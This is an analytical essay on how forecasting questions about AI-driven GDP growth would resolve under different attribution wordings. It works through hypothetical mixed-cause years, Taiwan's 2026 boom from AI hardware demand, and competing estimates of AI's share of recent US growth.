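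Conditional forecasts are useful for finding out what people expect AI to do, but they cannot establish afterwards what it did. They also still need a judge, because someone must decide which scenario occurred. LEAP also asks about slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the institute plans to survey the panel in December 2030 to decide which of these happened. Experts should find this easier than explaining a year's growth, since they can test AI systems directly. But only one scenario can occur, so nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the other two.

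### A year with two causes

These methods are easiest to apply when growth has a single cause. If an economy grows by 32% in a year, with 20 percentage points from recovery after a war and 12 from AI, how the question resolves depends on the exact wording of its attribution clause.

| Clause | X = 15 | X = 30 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| growth above X% "due to" AI | disputed | disputed | AI caused part of the growth |
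| growth above X% "primarily due to" AI | NO | NO | AI supplied 12 of 32 points, or 37.5% |
| growth above X% "would not have happened without" AI | NO | YES | growth without AI would have been 20% |
| "AI alone contributed at least X points" | NO | NO | AI contributed 12 points |

The phrase "due to" leaves the resolver to decide whether AI must have caused all, most or just a substantial part of the growth. "Because of AI" in the attributed wording has the same weakness.

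"Primarily due to" is clearer when growth has only two causes. With three, it could mean either that AI caused more than half of the growth or that it caused more than any other factor did. If AI contributed 12 percentage points, recovery 11 and a new oil field 9, AI would be the largest cause but account for only 37.5% of the growth.

The counterfactual wording, "would not have happened without", gives the oddest results. Growth would have been 20% without AI, so AI was necessary to pass a 30% threshold but not a 15% one, and raising the threshold changes the answer from NO to YES. The recovery was just as necessary, since AI could not have produced 30% growth without it. A careless resolver might also apply the clause to the exact figure of 32% instead of the threshold, and would then answer YES even if AI had added only one point.

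This wording also requires an estimate of growth without AI, which forecasters could provide in advance. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes job forecasts that include conditional questions about a world with no AI progress. Similar GDP forecasts would give a resolver a baseline that nobody had chosen to suit the result, though it would not account for an unforeseen war.

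Requiring a minimum contribution from AI comes closest to what most people want to know, but it also requires the most precise measurement. If economists could only estimate AI's contribution at between 8 and 16 percentage points, they could not determine whether it had met a 15-point threshold.

Even with perfect data, AI's contribution to growth would not always have a single value, because the effects of different causes multiply. If a recovery raises output by 20% and AI raises it by another 10%, output grows by 32% (1.20 × 1.10 = 1.32). AI's contribution is 12 percentage points if measured as the growth lost by removing AI, but 10 points if measured as the growth AI would have produced without the recovery. A question requiring that "AI alone" contribute at least 11 points could therefore resolve either way. The two measures differ more at the high growth rates these questions concern.

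AI might also have helped with the recovery. If AI systems had planned the repairs, and growth without any AI would have been 15%, AI's total contribution would be 17 points instead of 12, enough to pass a 15-point threshold.

The real questions would treat the mixed year very differently. Barnett could reasonably count it, because 12 points of AI-driven growth would be a clear link to AI. The market about developed countries might stay unresolved while economists argued over whether the growth was "due to" AI. The creator of the market on a visible break would probably count it, since even 10 points would stand out on their own. If the same thing happened to the whole world after human-level AI had arrived, the Metaculus question would resolve YES regardless of how much AI had contributed.

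In this case, the peak wording avoids the argument over how much of the growth was due to AI. If the recovery was complete, output was at 83.3% of its old peak before the year began, and growth of 32% brought it to 110%. Peak-relative growth was therefore 10%, so the question resolves NO at both thresholds. If output had already been at its peak and the other 20 points had come from a new oil field, peak-relative growth would have been the full 32%, and someone would again have had to decide how much was due to AI.

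## Taiwan and the United States: how much recent growth AI caused

Taiwan's statistics office expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, its fastest rate since 1978. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026) reports that the main reason is foreign demand for chips and servers for AI data centres. Few people dispute that explanation, but a resolver would still have to decide whether growth from making AI equipment is growth "due to AI". Economists disagree more about the United States, where their estimates of AI's share of growth in 2025 range from 92% to almost nothing.

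### Taiwan's growth by quarter

These figures show year-on-year growth in real GDP. They come from Trading Economics' *Taiwan Q3 Economic Growth Revised Upward*, *Taiwan Raises 2026 GDP Growth Outlook to 16-Year High*, EconoTimes and 鍾 (2026), in *近48年來新高！台灣全年經濟成長上看13.28％ 明年可達6.51%*. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is inferred from the others.

| Period | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|
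| Third quarter of 2025 | 8.42% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 12.65% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 14.55% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 14.39% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 10.42% |
| 2025 | 8.76% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 13.28% |

Forecasters did not expect Taiwan to grow this fast. In October 2025 the IMF projected growth of 2.1% for 2026, according to Taiwan News. The statistics office's forecast that autumn was about 3.5%, judging by the size of a later revision reported by Taipei Times (2026). By October 2026 the IMF had raised its projection to 10.7%.

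A question about whether Taiwan will grow by more than 10% in 2026 is now almost certain to resolve YES. Full-year growth could miss 10% only if fourth-quarter output fell below its level a year earlier. The peak wording gives the same answer, because output was already at a record in 2025. At a 15% threshold, the question resolves NO under both wordings.

A question about annualised quarterly growth would probably resolve YES for Taiwan at a 15% threshold. Taiwan's year-on-year growth rose from 8.42% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.65% in the fourth. Unless output was shrinking in late 2024, it grew by at least 3.9% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (1.1265 ÷ 1.0842 = 1.039), or 16.5% annualised. AI contributed a large part of that quarter's growth, unlike in the American and Irish quarters that passed the same threshold.

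Taiwan's annual growth has passed 10% without AI before. The economy grew by 10.25% in 2010, during the recovery from the financial crisis. Output had fallen by about 1.6% in 2009, so growth relative to the previous peak was only about 8.5%.

A question about "any country" might not cover Taiwan, which does not belong to the IMF or the United Nations. The IMF publishes Taiwan's GDP, but the World Bank does not list Taiwan separately, and the UN does not give it a Human Development Index score. The Manifold market on growth in developed countries requires a score above 0.80, so its resolver would have to decide whether to accept one that Taiwan calculates for itself.

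### Does demand for AI equipment count?

Most of Taiwan's early boom came from exports. They rose by 36.5% in the third quarter of 2025, and external trade contributed 7.57 of the 8.21 percentage points of growth reported at the time, or 92% (Taipei Times, 2025). But the exports included new smartphones as well as AI servers, and an official quoted in Taipei Times (2025) said customers had placed orders early.

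Exports' share of growth can fall even as AI's influence grows. In the third quarter of 2026, exports rose 21.1% and investment rose 26.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan GDP Grows 14.36% as AI Demand Lifts Third-Quarter Output* (2026). Part of that investment went into expanding chip production. A new chip factory counts as domestic investment, even if all its chips will go to American data centres.

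It is harder to decide what "due to AI" means. In the theory behind the 30% threshold, AI raises output by doing work that people used to do. Customers are buying Taiwan's electronics because of AI, but people and ordinary machines still do most of the work. An economist told Focus Taiwan that the electronics industry employs only about one million of the island's 11 million workers, and that many of the others had noticed little benefit.

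Taiwan's recent growth is probably "due to AI" in the ordinary sense of the phrase. It surged just as demand for AI equipment did, and without AI it would almost certainly have been much slower. By contrast, nobody credits cars with causing Guyana's boom, the other very fast growth of 2026. Many cars run on Guyana's oil, but demand from cars barely changed when its wells opened.

The argument against counting Taiwan's growth is that it is weak evidence of what AI can do. Output would have risen just as fast in 2026 even if the buyers' AI systems were useless, as long as the buyers had not yet found out. The creator of the Manifold market on a visible break in trend ruled that a recession after an AI bubble would be an effect of the AI industry, not of AI itself. By the same reasoning, a boom in building AI equipment would not count either.

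Barnett's market on the "AI revolution" might not count Taiwan either, because it requires a link to AI in the same country, and American companies develop most of the AI that runs on Taiwan's hardware. Taiwan hasn't reached that market's 30% threshold, so Barnett hasn't had to decide.

### Estimates for the United States

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Everything else grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%, Fortune (2025) reported. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

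Most of this gap comes from imports. Hatzius explained in remarks quoted by Futurism that most AI equipment comes from abroad. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so American GDP does not change. Investment and imports canceled out in the same way when Irish subsidiaries bought designs from abroad. Statisticians subtract imports to remove foreign output from the total, not because buying them reduces American production.

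Taiwan's GDP rises by the part of the $100 that Taiwan produced, and the GDP of the countries that supplied it rises by the rest. World GDP rises by the full $100, because imports and exports cancel out globally. The same purchases can therefore add almost nothing to American growth and a lot to Taiwan's.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculated that technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points.

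They also added up the output of technology industries instead of spending on equipment. This method, which includes the services that existing data centres sell, gave 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. They estimated that a fully used AI data centre earns back its cost in about a year, so sales of AI services could soon add as much to GDP as construction has.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) made a similar estimate at the Federal Reserve Board in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. For each type of spending, they essentially multiplied its share of GDP by its annualised growth. If computers make up 1% of GDP and spending on them rises by 8% in a quarter, the contribution is 1% × 8% × 4, or 0.32 percentage points. They counted software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtracted net imports of computers. The accounts don't separate business computers from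 household ones, so the researchers had to estimate the business share.

The table adds two more sets of estimates. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, used spending on information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. Knightley, writing for the bank ING, compared several definitions in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*

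| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | first half of 2025 | information equipment and software | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | third quarter of 2025 | four categories of spending | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first three quarters of 2025 | technology investment minus imports | about 20% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first half of 2025 | output of technology industries | about 40% |
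| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment, allowing for imports | about zero |
| Soto and colleagues | first quarter of 2026 | four categories minus net imports of computers | 35% |
| Knightley | year to the second quarter of 2026 | broad technology investment | 50% |
| Knightley | year to the second quarter of 2026 | narrower investment minus net imports | 36% |

### Other reasons the estimates differ

The national accounts have no separate line for AI. Knightley pointed out that the broad category of information processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments, and even the narrower computer category includes ordinary office machines. To estimate AI spending, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending and counts anything above it as AI. Soto and colleagues warned that such baselines become less reliable over time, as other changes affect spending.

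AI's percentage share of growth can also mislead when growth is low. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.2% that quarter, based on figures in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). AI's contribution was therefore nearly four times total growth before subtracting imports and about 70% of it after.

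Estimates of AI's share of growth also use different measures of growth. S&P Global estimated that data centres and related technology accounted for 80% of growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. That measure leaves out trade, so it does not subtract imported equipment.

Spending on AI may also replace other spending. Business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, and Knightley suspected that the AI boom had displaced some of it. The cause of the fall in home building in the third quarter of 2026 is more disputed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributed it to competition from data centres, while Knightley blamed high mortgage rates and house prices. If data centres did displace homes, more homes would have been built without AI, so simply subtracting AI spending from GDP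 overstates AI's effect.

Higher share prices work in the other direction, because households that feel richer spend more. Knightley estimated the extra spending at 0.44% of GDP by assuming that households spend 1.5 cents of each dollar of new wealth. An older estimate of 2.6 cents would raise this to about 0.76%. Both figures are based on the whole rise in household financial wealth since late 2022, and AI surely caused only part of it. They also measure a level of spending, which adds to growth only while it is rising.

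GDP may miss part of what AI produces. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022 but only $45 billion to measured GDP, according to Fortune (2025). *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the AI sector's output was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP, but that its quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600% a year.

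If statisticians adopted that adjustment, it alone could resolve a growth question. A sector that began the year at 0.6% of GDP and grew by 2,600% would add about 16 percentage points to growth at the previous year's prices. The American formula, which averages growth at old and new prices, would give about half as much.

### Three ways to measure AI's contribution

A resolver could add up AI spending, use growth accounting, or estimate what growth would have been without AI. Spending figures are available soonest, but they may not show how much growth AI caused. Platypus Economics attributed more than three-fifths of recent American growth to AI-related spending but cautioned that its figure was not a clean counterfactual.

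Growth accounting calculates how much each input, such as labour or capital, contributes to output growth by multiplying the input's growth by its share of national income. It attributes the rest of output growth to total factor productivity (TFP). Data centres add to capital and so may raise output per worker, but their effect on TFP is uncertain (The FRED Blog, 2026). Soto and colleagues found that productivity had grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, but that these trends had been fairly steady over time. The data therefore gave no clear sign yet that AI was raising productivity across the economy.

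Estimating what growth would have been without AI requires a model of how people would have behaved without it. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) takes a step toward such a model by treating the boom as a technology shock that makes equipment cheaper and more powerful. Economists can estimate the effects of such shocks from earlier episodes, though AI may not follow the same pattern.

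Suppose GDP rises from 100 to 104. AI investment rises by 3 and imports of AI equipment by 2.4, so spending contributes 3.0 points before imports and 0.6 after. For growth accounting, suppose the inputs change as follows:

- AI equipment earns 2% of national income and grows by 30%, contributing 0.6 points.
- Other capital earns 30% and grows by 2%, contributing 0.6 points.
- Labour earns 68% and grows by 1%, contributing 0.7 points.

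That leaves 2.1 points of TFP. If TFP normally grows by 1.0 point and the resolver credits AI with the extra 1.1 points, AI's total contribution is 1.7 points. Without AI, companies might have bought other equipment that added 0.3 points. Growth would then have been 2.6% (4.0 − 1.7 + 0.3), so AI's net effect would be 1.4 points.

Now suppose a question requires growth above 2.5% that "would not have happened without AI".

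| Measure | AI's contribution | Growth without AI | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending before imports | 3.0 | 1.0% | YES |
| Spending after imports | 0.6 | 3.4% | NO |
| Growth accounting | 1.7 | 2.3% | YES |
| Counterfactual | 1.4 | 2.6% | NO |

Only the counterfactual estimate addresses the question in the clause. But its result depends on the 0.3 points attributed to equipment that nobody bought, and a resolver who put that figure at 0.1 would answer YES.

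### Clauses that the resolver could not settle

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI investment added about as much as these imports subtracted. AI's net contribution was therefore close to zero, compared with about 1.5 points before subtracting imports.

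The table applies five attribution clauses to that quarter, with a 4% threshold, and to Taiwan's forecast growth in 2026, with a 10% threshold.

| Clause | Taiwan, X = 10 | United States, X = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| growth above X% "due to" AI | undecidable: depends on whether demand for equipment counts | undecidable: 1.5 points or about zero |
| "primarily due to" AI | undecidable for the same reason | NO: at most about 35% of growth |
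| "would not have happened without" AI | YES | undecidable: growth without AI was 2.8% or 4.3% |
| "AI alone contributed at least X points" | undecidable: 9.7 or 11.2 points | NO |
| "clearly linked" to AI developed or used in the country | undecidable: Taiwan mainly makes the hardware | YES |

The counterfactual clause works for Taiwan because AI has to explain only 3.3 of the 13.28 points of growth, whether it produced the output or created demand for it. The minimum-contribution clause fails because it needs an exact baseline. Subtracting the statistics office's autumn 2025 forecast leaves 9.7 points for AI, while subtracting the IMF's leaves 11.2. Both forecasts already assumed some AI demand, so neither shows what growth would have been without AI. Milder American tariffs may also explain part of the growth above the forecasts.

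Better data could narrow the dispute over American growth, but it would not settle what "due to" means in Taiwan's case. The American dispute would also matter less at the thresholds forecasters use. If American output grew by 16% in a year with no rebound, war or other large shock, a resolver could be confident that growth would have stayed below 15% without AI, whichever method economists preferred.
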